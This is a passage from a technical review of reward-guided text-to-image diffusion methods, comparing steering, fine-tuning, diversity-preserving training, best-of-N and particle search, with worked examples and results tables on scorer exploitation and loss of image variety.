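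Fine-tuned models are easier to inspect before release. Their weights are fixed, so a developer can generate thousands of images, count the faults and expect users to see about the same rate. Steering creates a new optimization problem with every prompt, scorer and guidance weight, and nobody can test all the combinations in advance. But steering makes it easier to trace a fault after an image is generated. The program can save the unsteered image, every intermediate version and the score after each update, so a person can see when a fault such as an extra finger appeared. For a fine-tuned model, the best equivalent is to run the old and new weights on the same noise, as Zhang and colleagues did for their human comparison.

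### Networks that learn to steer

Some recent methods train a network to do the steering, which makes them hard to classify as either steering or fine-tuning. LeNO, described earlier, learns corrections to the starting noise from score values. *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses the scorer's gradient for the same purpose. It is meant to replace ReNO's search for each image with a single pass through a trained network.

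They don't fine-tune the generator itself because calculating the KL penalty for a one-step generator requires the probability density of its images, which is impractical for a large network. If the penalty is badly estimated or too weak, fine-tuning can raise the score while moving the images away from the intended distribution. With the generator frozen, the penalty can be applied to the noise instead, whose original distribution is a simple Gaussian.

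In place of the reward-tilted distribution of images, the method aims for tilted noise:

p*(z) ∝ N(z; 0, I) · exp(s(M_θ(z)))

Here β is 1 and N is the Gaussian density. All noise vectors that produce the same image get the same factor exp(s), so the frozen generator turns this noise into exactly the reward-tilted distribution of images. The program trains a network f to approximate it by minimizing the average of

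½‖f(z)‖² − s(M_θ(z + f(z)))

The squared length of the correction stands in for the KL divergence between the changed noise and a Gaussian. With J for the derivative of f with respect to z, and as long as z + f(z) is a one-to-one map, the exact divergence is

E[½‖f(z)‖² + tr J − log |det(I + J)|]

If the correction changes little from one noise vector to the next, J is small and the last two terms nearly cancel. Those terms matter when the correction squeezes the noise together. If f halves every noise vector, the squared-length penalty is 0.125 nats per entry, while the true divergence is 0.318. If f sent all noise to the same point, the true divergence would be infinite, but the penalty would still be finite. The approximation therefore protects least against changes that would make images more alike.

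When the approximation holds, it also limits the change in the images, because passing two distributions through the same generator can't increase the KL divergence between them. Eyring and colleagues applied the method to SD-Turbo, SANA-Sprint and FLUX-schnell, and report that it recovers a substantial part of the gain from optimizing each image, with a fraction of the computation.

HyperAlign adjusts the generator's weights for each image. A second network takes the current noisy latent, the noise level and the prompt, and outputs small changes to those weights. It can do this at every denoising step, once at the start, or only at a few important steps. Xie, Guo and Gong tested HyperAlign on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. They designed it for generators that use many steps, whereas Noise Hypernetworks targets distilled generators, which use few.

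To limit reward hacking, the second network is trained on human preference data, which shows it images that people chose, as well as on the score. The protection is limited by what those examples cover. If people often chose vivid images, the data may encourage the same drift towards saturation as a scorer trained on similar choices.

Like steering, both methods leave the base weights unchanged and can be switched off. But as with LeNO, the added network can carry a learned weakness into every later image, and inspecting the frozen generator alone would not reveal it. A developer has to test the two together, and again whenever either one changes.

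### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of steering and fine-tuning would use the same generator, scorer and prompts, and run both methods at several strengths. A higher target score doesn't show which method uses the scorer more safely, so the comparison would be made at equal distance from the base model or at equal quality as rated by people. At equal distance, the better method is the one whose images people prefer. If human-rated quality is equal, a much higher target score suggests that a method has raised the score without improving the images in ways people notice.

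It is difficult to compare the two methods at an equal distance from the original model. For a fine-tuned model with an SDE sampler, the KL divergence can be bounded by summing the squared difference between the old and new predicted means, divided by 2σ_t², over the denoising steps. Noise optimization has no such formula, because the distribution of its images depends on a long search from each starting noise. Distances between sets of images, such as CMMD, work for both methods but rely on CLIP features, which many of the scorers also use. Human ratings are slower to collect, but they work for both methods and don't rely on CLIP.

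None of the comparisons described above meets these conditions. Tang and colleagues put both approaches in one table, but with borrowed results and no human ratings. Zhang and colleagues collected human judgements of fine-tuned models only, as did Shen and colleagues, and MIRA's volunteers saw only images from steering. A new comparison could start with DDPO and 3 minutes of DNO, which reach nearly equal aesthetic scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in Tang and colleagues' table. If people rated images from both methods for the same prompts, any clear preference would have to come from something the aesthetic predictor does not measure.

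## Loss of variety across images

In stylistic collapse, images become more alike as optimization pulls them towards the look a scorer favours. Unlike oversaturation or malformation, this is visible only across multiple images. Each image may be good on its own, so a person or a held-out scorer judging one image at a time can miss the problem.

Images can lose variety within a prompt, so that every picture of an astronaut has the same pose and background. They can also lose it across prompts, so that a cat, a bridge and a bowl of soup share one palette and one kind of lighting. Loss within a prompt lowers the average distance between images made for that prompt. A common style across prompts is harder to measure. Pictures of a cat and a bridge differ greatly whatever their colours, so the average distance over all images can stay high while their styles converge.

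### A generator with three styles

Suppose that, for some prompt, the base model makes images in three styles with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the scorer gives these styles 0, 1 and 2 points, respectively. The table shows how reward tilting changes the probabilities. Its last column is the exponential of the entropy −Σ p log p, which can be read as an effective number of styles. It equals 3 when all three styles are equally common and 1 when only one is left.

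| | Style scoring 0 | Style scoring 1 | Style scoring 2 | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Weak optimization increases variety here, because the scorer happens to favour the rarest style. Strong optimization nearly eliminates the other two.

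The last row follows from the objective. Without a penalty, fine-tuning maximizes the average score, which reaches 2 only if every image has the top style. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* proves the same for individual images. The distribution with the highest average score contains only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, or a mixture of images that tie for highest. The paper concludes that reward hacking is inevitable without regularization and does not come from deficient scorers.

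That conclusion uses "reward hacking" to mean loss of variety. The proof shows that a better scorer can't prevent collapse by itself, since even a perfect predictor of how people rate single images has a highest-rated image. How close a real training run gets to this optimum is left open, because a network can't represent every distribution and training stops after a limited time.

The proof also implies less variety across prompts. The LAION predictor's score does not depend on the prompt, so the same image scores highest for every prompt. With preference models, the part of the score shared by all prompts also pushes images toward a common look.

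### Collapse after fine-tuning

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, the original DRaFT paper, describes fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION predictor with 45 prompts, each naming a common animal. The images improved at first, then converged on very similar pictures with high scores.

One of the two remedies the team tried was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the scorer during training so that the generator can't rely on any one of them. The images still collapsed at a dropout rate of 95%. The proof above still applies because averaging a scorer over all its random dropouts gives another fixed score for each image, and some image still scores highest.

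The other remedy was a bonus for differences between images in the same training batch, measured either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, a distance that compares two images' features in a neural network. Odd styles can increase these differences as easily as new poses can. A large LPIPS bonus made the images more varied, but it lowered their aesthetic scores and made some of them overly stylized.

The reward-diversity study repeated DRaFT on a larger scale, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore and HPSv2 with 50,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. To measure variety, the researchers generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts, using the same random seeds for every model. In one example, the base version of Stable Diffusion XL drew an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn in many poses and settings. After fine-tuning on PickScore, the poses and backgrounds were nearly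 all alike.

FID registers a change of style as well as a loss of spread, so the study introduced a spectral distance. It takes image features from the Inception network, finds the directions in which each set varies most, and compares the variances along them:

distance = Σ (λᵢ − λ′ᵢ)²

Here λᵢ is the i-th largest variance in the base model's set and λ′ᵢ is the i-th largest in the other set. If the base variances are 4 and 1, a set with variances 1 and 0.25 is at a distance of about 9.6. A set with variances 4 and 1 is at distance zero even if it has a different average look and varies in different directions. The measure therefore compares spread separately from style, but it doesn't show whether the remaining variation is in poses or only in colour. It also doesn't register a new palette shared by every image.

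### Mixing the old and new models

A KL penalty during training is the usual remedy, but the researchers found its weight hard to set. On PickScore, Stable Diffusion XL produced good images with a weight of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Testing each weight took a separate run of 32 GPU-hours.

They proposed Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which needs no further training and restores variety while the sampler runs. At each denoising step, it mixes the predictions of the base model and the fine-tuned model:

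prediction = γ(t) · base + (1 − γ(t)) · fine-tuned

The base model's weight, γ, is 1 at the start of sampling and falls to 0 at the end. The early steps determine the composition, so it comes from the base model, and the fine-tuned model adds the detail. A user can change γ without retraining, but the sampler has to run both networks at every step where it mixes them.

For generators trained on PickScore, AIG gave a better trade-off between score and variety than a KL penalty or LoRA scaling, which shrinks the learned weight changes by the same factor at every step. The advantage was smaller with HPSv2. In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine images for the same prompt, and they favoured AIG over plain DRaFT for both diversity and quality. These votes are more direct evidence of diversity than a feature distance, because the voters saw several images at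 once.

AIG mainly addresses variety within a prompt. The fine-tuned model still controls the last steps, so the texture and colours it tends to produce can appear in every picture. The method also assumes that each kind of image the base model makes has a high-scoring version nearby. The researchers think this is usually true for changes of style but not for corrections to the number or position of objects.

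### Training methods that reward variety

Newer generators also collapse. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, and they explain why a KL penalty only partly helps. In the example, the exact solution at β = 0.25 still produces the middle style in 5% of images. But GRPO estimates the penalty from the current model's own images. Once a style's share falls to 0.1%, only about 6% of 64-image batches contain it, and the rest give no direct signal to bring it back.

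*DiverseGRPO* (2025) traces the collapse to scoring each image separately and adds a reward that depends on the whole set of images for a prompt. The three styles show why this can work. Suppose training maximizes the average score plus twice the probability that two randomly chosen images have different styles:

Σ pᵢsᵢ + 2(1 − Σ pᵢ²)

The best shares are then 0.08, 0.33 and 0.58, compared with 0, 0 and 1 for the average score alone. These shares don't depend on the base model, so the bonus would give a style that the base model almost never makes as much support as a common one.

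Liu and colleagues' method, DRIFT, also rewards differences within a group of images. It calculates these differences with DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two images look. DRIFT caps this reward because noisy, low-quality images can look very different from everything else. It also adds noise to the encoded prompt and trains on groups of similar images, which leaves out those with extreme scores.

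DRIFT claims to prove that its diversity bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The theorem it adapts requires the diversity term to have the same value at the end of every run, but DRIFT computes the whole bonus from the finished images, so its final value can differ between runs. The bonus therefore changes the objective, which is how it can counteract collapse.

The next table gives Liu and colleagues' results for training on PickScore. They rescaled PickScore to run from 0 to 1. The Vendi score is an effective number of distinct images, calculated from all the pairwise similarities much as the effective number of styles was above.

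| Method | SD 1.5: DreamSim diversity | SD 1.5: Vendi | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 3.5: DreamSim diversity | SD 3.5: Vendi | SD 3.5: PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.748 | 79.0 | 0.265 | 0.647 | 72.7 | 0.173 |
| GRPO | 0.380 | 36.9 | 0.593 | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.735 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.415 | 43.7 | 0.550 | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.741 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.450 | 41.4 | 0.653 | 0.440 | 42.6 | 0.859 |
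| DRIFT | 0.570 | 44.9 | 0.919 | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.913 |

GRPO halved the effective number of images on both generators. DRIFT reached much higher scores than GRPO and kept somewhat more variety, but it still lost about 40% of the base model's variety. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT's advantage looks large in DreamSim, which it optimized, but its Vendi score, which it did not optimize, was only slightly higher than the ordinary KL penalty's (44.9 versus 43.7).

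The learning algorithm can also affect variety, even without a diversity bonus. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compared PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, with LOOP, which scores each image relative to the average of the others in its group. In tests using aesthetic scores on four animal prompts, PPO gave the least variety on every prompt, while LOOP with groups of four had higher scores and more variety than PPO. The trade-off between score and variety is therefore not fixed, at least before training gets close to the optimum.

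### Search first, then train

*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents DAV, a method that alternates between steering and fine-tuning. The search step steers the current model towards its reward-tilted distribution. At each denoising step, it generates several candidates, using the scorer's gradient where one is available, and picks among them at random, favouring those with higher predicted scores. The training step then updates the model to make the denoising runs found by the search more probable.

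DAV's training step minimizes KL(search results ‖ model), while the usual penalized objective amounts to minimizing KL(model ‖ target), which penalizes missing styles less. Suppose the target is the tilted shares 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and the model makes only the middle style. KL(model ‖ target) is then log(1/0.38), or 0.97 nats, a moderate penalty for omitting two styles. KL(target ‖ model) is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to images that the target contains. The training step therefore pushes the model to cover every style that the search found.

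But each search starts from the latest model, so the tilts accumulate. Even if both steps were exact, four rounds at β = 1 would multiply the original probabilities by exp(4s), the same as a single tilt at β = 0.25. The top style would then make up 95% of the images. A variant called DAV-KL counteracts this by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Lee and colleagues tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 40 animal prompts and the LAION predictor as the target. For DDPO and DRaFT, they used the last checkpoint before severe over-optimization.

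| Method | LAION aesthetic score | Average LPIPS distance | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS (frozen model) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DAV scored higher than DRaFT and kept more variety, without lowering ImageReward. DAV-KL kept even more variety but had a lower aesthetic score. The distances in the table are averages over images for all 40 prompts, so part of each distance comes from differences between animals.

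### Variety under noise optimization

Noise optimization improves each image separately, and its objective doesn't directly push the images towards each other. Whether they lose variety depends on the shape of the score. With the linear score in the earlier two-dimensional example, every update moves all points by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change. If the score has a single peak, all points move towards it. For example, if the generator passes a number x through unchanged and the score is −(x − 3)²/2, a step size of 0.05 shrinks every gap by 5% per update, and about 8% of the original gap remains after 50 updates.

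If there are several peaks, images that start from different noise can end up at different peaks. Suppose each of the three styles has its own peak and no image moves from one style to another. The shares then stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 however long the optimization runs, although the images within each style may become more alike.

Eyring and colleagues found that ReNO increased variety. They made images from 50 random seeds for each of about 100 PartiPrompts prompts and used DINO, a vision network trained without labels, to calculate the images' average similarity, which is lower when variety is greater.

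| Generator | DINO similarity | LPIPS value |
|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.770 | 0.382 |
| SD-Turbo with ReNO | 0.712 | 0.246 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 steps | 0.623 | 0.243 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.835 | 0.391 |
| SDXL-Turbo with ReNO | 0.763 | 0.291 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, 50 steps | 0.700 | 0.351 |

LPIPS is normally a distance, as in Lee and colleagues' table, so the fall from 0.382 to 0.246 in the LPIPS column would normally mean less variety. Eyring and colleagues treat it as a similarity and read the fall as a gain, which is probably right. If the values were distances, SD-Turbo would make more varied images than the 50-step Stable Diffusion 2.1, which contradicts the DINO column. Stable Diffusion 2.1's value of 0.243 would also be very small next to the distance of 0.65 that Lee and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 1.5, even allowing for their mix of subjects. The values make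 sense as one minus the usual distance, which would give distances of 0.757 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.618 for SD-Turbo.

One-step generators have little variety, which Eyring and colleagues attribute to adversarial training, so ReNO had a lot of room to increase it. By DINO similarity, ReNO closed about 40% of the gap between SD-Turbo and Stable Diffusion 2.1, and about half of the gap for the SDXL pair. We can't infer from this result whether noise optimization would preserve the variety of a generator that already has a lot, or what would happen after more than 50 updates.

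Eyring and colleagues suspect that the extra variety comes from the structure ReNO adds to the noise. If so, the extra variety depends on the noise becoming less typical, which their regularizer was supposed to limit.

A later paper, *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026), also found no loss of variety when it optimized latents for the aesthetic score. The Vendi score across 1,125 optimized images was 6.97, compared with 6.42 for unoptimized images from the same starting latents and 6.61 for unoptimized images from independent ones. The Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes the images confidently and they cover many classes, was slightly lower for the optimized images (21.10, compared with 22.33 and 21.57). The paper treats both differences as ordinary variation. Neither measure would necessarily detect a shared palette,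 since images of different subjects still count as distinct.

### Variety under stepwise guidance

No one seems to have published a measurement of how plain stepwise guidance changes variety as the guidance weight grows. In theory, exact guidance samples from the reward-tilted distribution, so at β = 0.25 it would give 95% of the images the top style even though the generator's weights never change. The usual one-step estimate might make the loss of variety larger or smaller.

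The nearest measurement is for DAS, in Lee and colleagues' table. DAS searches for high-scoring images during sampling and leaves the model frozen. It reached the same aesthetic score as DRaFT, 7.22, but its average LPIPS distance stayed at the base model's 0.65, while DRaFT's fell to 0.46. Because the scores match, weaker optimization can't explain the difference. This is the clearest sign that steering can preserve variety that fine-tuning loses, but it comes from a single generator and aesthetic predictor, and DAS uses a search that plain guidance lacks.

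Search can also reduce variety. Some methods denoise a population of candidates together and repeatedly replace low-scoring ones with copies of high-scoring ones, so several finished images may descend from the same noisy latent. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) warns that this resampling can reduce diversity when a few candidates get most of the weight or the predicted scores are inaccurate. A mistaken choice early in sampling can give a whole batch the same composition.

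## Combining scorers, stopping early and searching without gradients

An image that fools one scorer may not fool another, so optimizing several scorers together should make exploitation harder. How much harder depends on whether the scorers make the same mistakes. The earlier example of a target scorer and a held-out scorer extends to n scorers. If each adds up real quality q, a shared error c and an independent error a of its own, all with variance 1, the average of the scores is

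q + c + (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n

Tilting towards this average at β = 1 raises q and c by one point each and the last term by 1/n. Quality accounts for a third of the rise with one scorer and 44% with four. Its share cannot exceed half with any number of scorers, because averaging does not reduce c.

### ReNO's four scorers, alone and together

Eyring and colleagues ran ReNO on SD-Turbo with every combination of their four scorers. The table gives some of the results on T2I-CompBench's attribute prompts, along with the LAION aesthetic score, which none of these runs optimized.

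| Scorers optimized | Colour | Shape | Texture | LAION aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| PickScore and HPSv2 | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.677 | 5.776 |
| HPSv2 and ImageReward | 0.771 | 0.623 | 0.752 | 5.692 |
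| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

ImageReward alone gave most of the improvement in colour but slightly lowered the aesthetic score. With all four scorers, colour improved a little more and the aesthetic score rose. HPSv2 and ImageReward together did almost as well as all four, so the main benefit came from pairing a scorer that rewards fidelity with one that rewards looks. The benchmark's BLIP-based judge may exaggerate ImageReward's advantage.

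Eyring and colleagues also tried the aesthetic predictor as an objective but left it out of the combination. The score rose, but the images didn't always look better. Averaging the predictor with other scorers would have reduced the effect of its errors without removing them.

In another test, they used ReNO to optimize three of the scorers and measured the held-out fourth. On SD-Turbo, the held-out score rose for 80% of images when it was CLIPScore and for 90–95% when it was one of the others, so the gains are not specific to one scorer. The scorers could still share an error, since held-out scores also rose in Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on FLUX.1-dev while human ratings fell.

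A weighted sum also lets a gain on one scorer offset a loss on another. In ReNO's sum, a two-point drop in PickScore lowers the total by 0.1, and a gain of 0.1 on ImageReward cancels it. If PickScore's numbers are in the units of its training loss, then under the Bradley-Terry formula the PickScore drop corresponds to 88% of people preferring the old image, while the ImageReward gain corresponds to only 52% preferring the new one.

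### A separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues argue that tuning the weights can't solve the problem, because prompts differ in how high their images can score. They show this difference for a scorer called ICT by generating 50 images for each of 20 prompts. Suppose the highest score an image can get without being overrated is 0.9 for one prompt and 0.7 for another. Training all images towards 0.9 would push the second prompt's images past 0.7, into the range where they are overrated. A target of 0.7 would leave the first prompt's images worse than they could be.

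The argument works for a loss that measures distance from a target, like DOODL's. It doesn't work for the loss that Ba and colleagues criticize,

L(x) = C − Σ wₖ sₖ(x)

where C is the supposed common upper limit. C is a constant, so its gradient is zero and its value can't affect the training. The real trouble with this loss is that it has no stopping point for any prompt, and a separate target for each prompt would supply one.

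To build those targets before training, their program generates a set of images for each prompt and scores them with every scorer. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto frontier. For example, if three images have score pairs (0.30, 0.70), (0.26, 0.80) and (0.25, 0.68), the first two are on the frontier and both dominate the third.

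During training, the program uses optimal transport to match the scores of new, dominated images with those on the frontier. This method turns one distribution into the other while minimizing the total squared distance between matched score vectors. Every frontier point has to receive its share, so the images can't all move towards the nearest point. The minimized total is the loss, and its gradient updates the generator's weights.

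The frontier comes from images the generator already makes, so the target is within reach. But the same scorers define the frontier, so an image with six fingers that they all overrate would be on it and become a target.

Ba and colleagues use better scorers to reduce this risk. ICT and another scorer, HP, predicted 88% of human choices on two preference datasets, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. When their vision-language judge detects early signs of collapse, the program drops the weak scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Training then continues with the strong scorers and takes its targets from the best new images, which removes the original ceiling. A scorer that is accurate on ordinary pairs may still be exploited at this stage.

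With the full method, 17.1% of images improved on all four scorers, 3.4 percentage points more than with the strongest baseline. Most images still got worse or stayed the same on at least one scorer. The method fine-tunes the generator, but the idea could also work for steering. A program could generate a few dozen unsteered images for the user's prompt and stop optimizing once the steered image matched the best of them.

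### Deciding when to stop

ReNO makes 50 updates for every prompt, but fewer are often enough. With about 17 updates, which take about 7 seconds per image, SD-Turbo with ReNO already did better on the attribute prompts than Stable Diffusion XL with 50 denoising steps.

No fixed number of updates suits every prompt, because prompts differ in how much real improvement is possible and how quickly the score rises. Suppose the score rises by 0.1 points per update for two prompts, but the images can really improve by 3 points for one and 0.5 for the other. The best stopping points are 30 updates for the first and 5 for the second. A limit of 20 loses a third of the possible gain on the first prompt and allows 15 updates of scorer exploitation on the second.

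ReNO returns the highest-scoring image of the run, which gives no protection against exploitation, because if exploitation raises the score, ReNO selects the exploited image. A useful stopping rule has to use a measure that stops rising when the image stops improving.

A held-out scorer is the obvious candidate for deciding when to stop. Its score fluctuates, so the program should wait for several declines before stopping, then return to the image from before they began. This rule fails if the held-out scorer shares the guiding scorer's error. Choosing the image with the highest held-out score also slightly optimizes for that scorer, so a fair evaluation needs another measure.

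A vision-language judge can look for named faults instead. Ba and colleagues paid 1.5 cents per check for GPT-4o, and at that price checking all 50 versions of an image would cost 75 cents. If a fault persists once it appears, a binary search can find the first faulty version in about six checks, which cost 9 cents.

Detecting reward hacking late does more harm in fine-tuning than in noise optimization. Ba and colleagues found it difficult to recover during fine-tuning once reward hacking was pronounced. Noise optimization leaves the generator unchanged, so a program that saves every version of the image can go back to an earlier one. But stopping early only selects a point on the path the optimizer took, so if the first updates only add saturation, no point on that path is better than the start.

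### Choosing the best of N images

Best-of-N avoids the path altogether. The program generates N images from independent noise, scores them and keeps the best. Let u be the share of the base model's images that score lower than a given image. Best-of-N selects that image with N u^(N−1) times its original probability density, because the other N − 1 images must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected images gives the KL divergence from the base model:

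log N − (N − 1)/N

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as an upper bound, which is exact if no two images ever tie. If the generator has only a few possible outputs, the true divergence levels off as N grows, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows with examples. The bound is 2.9 nats for N = 50 and 5.7 nats for N = 800.

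Such slow growth limits both exploitation and the gain. In *MIRA*'s experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average aesthetic score was 5.37 for single images, 6.04 for the best of 30 and 6.11 for the best of 50. GPT-4o preferred the best-of-50 image to an unsteered one for 25 of 45 prompts, which is hardly more than chance.

Selection works better when the base model's images vary widely in how well they match the prompt. In Eyring and colleagues' comparison, ImageSelect, which picks among images from different starting noises, raised SD-Turbo's colour result from 0.551 to 0.722, about three-quarters of ReNO's gain.

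The earlier best-of-50 example showed that a small divergence doesn't guarantee sound images. It doesn't guarantee variety either. The divergence in the other direction, from the base model to best-of-N, is up to N − 1 − log N, or 45 nats for N = 50, because selection almost never returns the low-scoring images that the base model often makes.

*Training-Free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (Yeh, Lee and Chen, 2025) presents Demon, a method that searches for good noise at every denoising step. Demon tries several random noise vectors, estimates the finished image each would produce, and scores that image. In the version that worked best, vectors with above-average scores get positive weights and the others get negative ones. Demon then adds the weighted vectors, rescales the sum to the usual length and uses it as the noise for that step.

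On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Demon raised the average aesthetic score from 5.34 to 7.35 in 18 minutes per image. Best-of-N levelled off at about 6.5, even with 800 calls to the scorer. ImageReward, which Demon did not optimize in this test, stayed at about zero, while PickScore and HPSv2 rose. According to Yeh and colleagues, Demon resists reward hacking because it does not use backpropagation.

That explanation is incomplete, because Demon also follows an estimate of the gradient. For small changes, a sum of random vectors weighted by their effect on the score points roughly along the gradient. The combined noise is no longer a random draw, so the best-of-N bound doesn't apply to it. The estimate is rough because Demon tries only a few vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions. It is unlikely to find a precise pixel pattern that raises the score, but it can easily find that brighter colours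 do.

### Searching with particles

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced Feynman-Kac steering, which selects among unfinished images. It works as follows:

1. Draw k noisy latents, called particles.
2. Denoise each particle for a few steps, using a sampler that adds fresh noise.
3. Estimate the finished image that each particle will become, and score it.
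4. Give each particle a weight, called its potential, that depends on the score.
5. Draw k particles from the current set in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones are copied and weak ones disappear.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the images are finished.

Without the fresh noise, copies of a particle would all become the same image. *SteerX* (2025), which uses the method for 3D scenes, states that the product of the potentials over a whole run must equal exp(s(x₀)/β). One way to meet this condition is to set the potential at each round to exp(change in predicted score/β), counting the first prediction as a change from zero. The changes then add up to the final score.

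If four particles' predicted scores have changed by 0, 0, 1 and 2 points since the last round, their weights at β = 1 are 1, 1, 2.7 and 7.4. On average, the particle with the largest gain gets 2.4 of the four places in the next round, and each of the two with no gain gets 0.3.

With unlimited particles, the finished images follow the reward-tilted distribution. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same kind of target and a frozen base model for both image generators and diffusion language models. With few particles, the result depends heavily on early predictions. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* notes that the potentials usually approximate the soft value from stepwise guidance theory, which is the log of the expected exponentiated score. This approximation is poor early in denoising, and the program can't recover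 particles it has discarded.

Repeated selection can also drift further than best-of-N. Choosing the best of 16 finished images makes no image more than 16 times as probable. Selecting among 16 particles four times during a run can raise that factor to 16⁴, or 65,536, which allows a divergence of up to about 11 nats. Particle methods can therefore reach higher scores than best-of-N with the same number of candidates, but they can also exploit the scorer more.

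DAS, from *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (2025), is a particle method that also uses the scorer's gradient. It moves each particle along the gradient before weighting it. Selection starts weak and strengthens as the images become clearer. DAS aims to sample from the reward-tilted distribution instead of finding its highest-scoring image. This preserves variety, but even exact sampling favours images the scorer overrates when β is small.

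The results for DAS are mostly encouraging. In Lee and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS matched DRaFT's aesthetic score and had a much higher held-out ImageReward score.

*MIRA* compares its method with four search methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, giving each method the same time per prompt. One of the four, CoDe, selects among candidates after each block of denoising steps. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image across 45 prompts.

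| Compared with | Aesthetic score as target | Brightness as target | Darkness as target | Peak memory of search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 53.33% | 82.22% | 80.00% | 2.6 GB |
| Feynman-Kac steering, 16 particles | 57.78% | 73.33% | 75.56% | 20.6 GB |
| CoDe, 20 candidates | 55.56% | 77.78% | 73.33% | 24.5 GB |
| DAS, 8 particles | 37.78% | 80.00% | 77.78% | 23.9 GB |

With 45 prompts, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so none of the aesthetic results differs clearly from an even split. The result against DAS is the furthest from even, with 17 wins for MIRA and 28 for DAS. MIRA had won 62% against best-of-50 when it could use 5 minutes per image and best-of-50 took 1.6 minutes, so much of that lead came from the extra time.

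The brightness and darkness results show that choosing among the base model's images won't produce a kind of image the model hardly ever makes. Best-of-50 raised average brightness only from −0.12 to 0.11, while MIRA reached 0.81 in its 5-minute runs. This limit is a disadvantage when the user wants a very bright image, but it also protects against a scorer that overrates such images.

### Optimizing the empty prompt

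Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, leave the noise alone and change an input that classifier-free guidance already uses. With c for the prompt's encoding and φ for the encoding of an empty prompt, guidance combines the network's two noise predictions:

ε̃ = ε(φ) + w[ε(c) − ε(φ)]

At w = 5, this equals 5ε(c) − 4ε(φ), so the sampler moves away from whatever φ describes. Users often exploit this by replacing the empty prompt with a "negative prompt" such as "blurry". The method, Null-TTA, in effect searches for the negative prompt that raises the score most, which need not be made of words.

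At each denoising step, the program makes several gradient updates to φ using the score of the one-step estimate x̂₀, with more updates later in the run, when the estimate is sharper. It then draws three candidates for the next latent and keeps the one with the highest predicted score.

The argument for Null-TTA is that noise has no semantic structure, so an optimizer can raise the score with patterns that mean nothing to people. Text encodings do have this structure, so changing one should change the image in a meaningful way. The next table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the target and PickScore values divided by 100.

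| Scorer | No steering | DNO | DAS | Null-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (target) | 0.218 | 0.289 | 0.258 | 0.315 |
| HPSv2 | 0.279 | 0.290 | 0.289 | 0.294 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 5.232 | 5.075 | 5.382 | 5.431 |
| ImageReward | 0.339 | 0.396 | 0.871 | 0.946 |

Null-TTA had the highest score on all four. In a blind study with 16 people and 800 comparisons, its images ranked first in 42% of cases, DNO's in 31% and DAS's in 27%. The participants did not see unsteered images, so the study doesn't show how much each method improved on the base model. DAS scored far higher than DNO on ImageReward, but the participants slightly preferred DNO. If the study used PickScore as the target, as the paper's example images did, this mismatch shows that even a held-out scorer can disagree with people.

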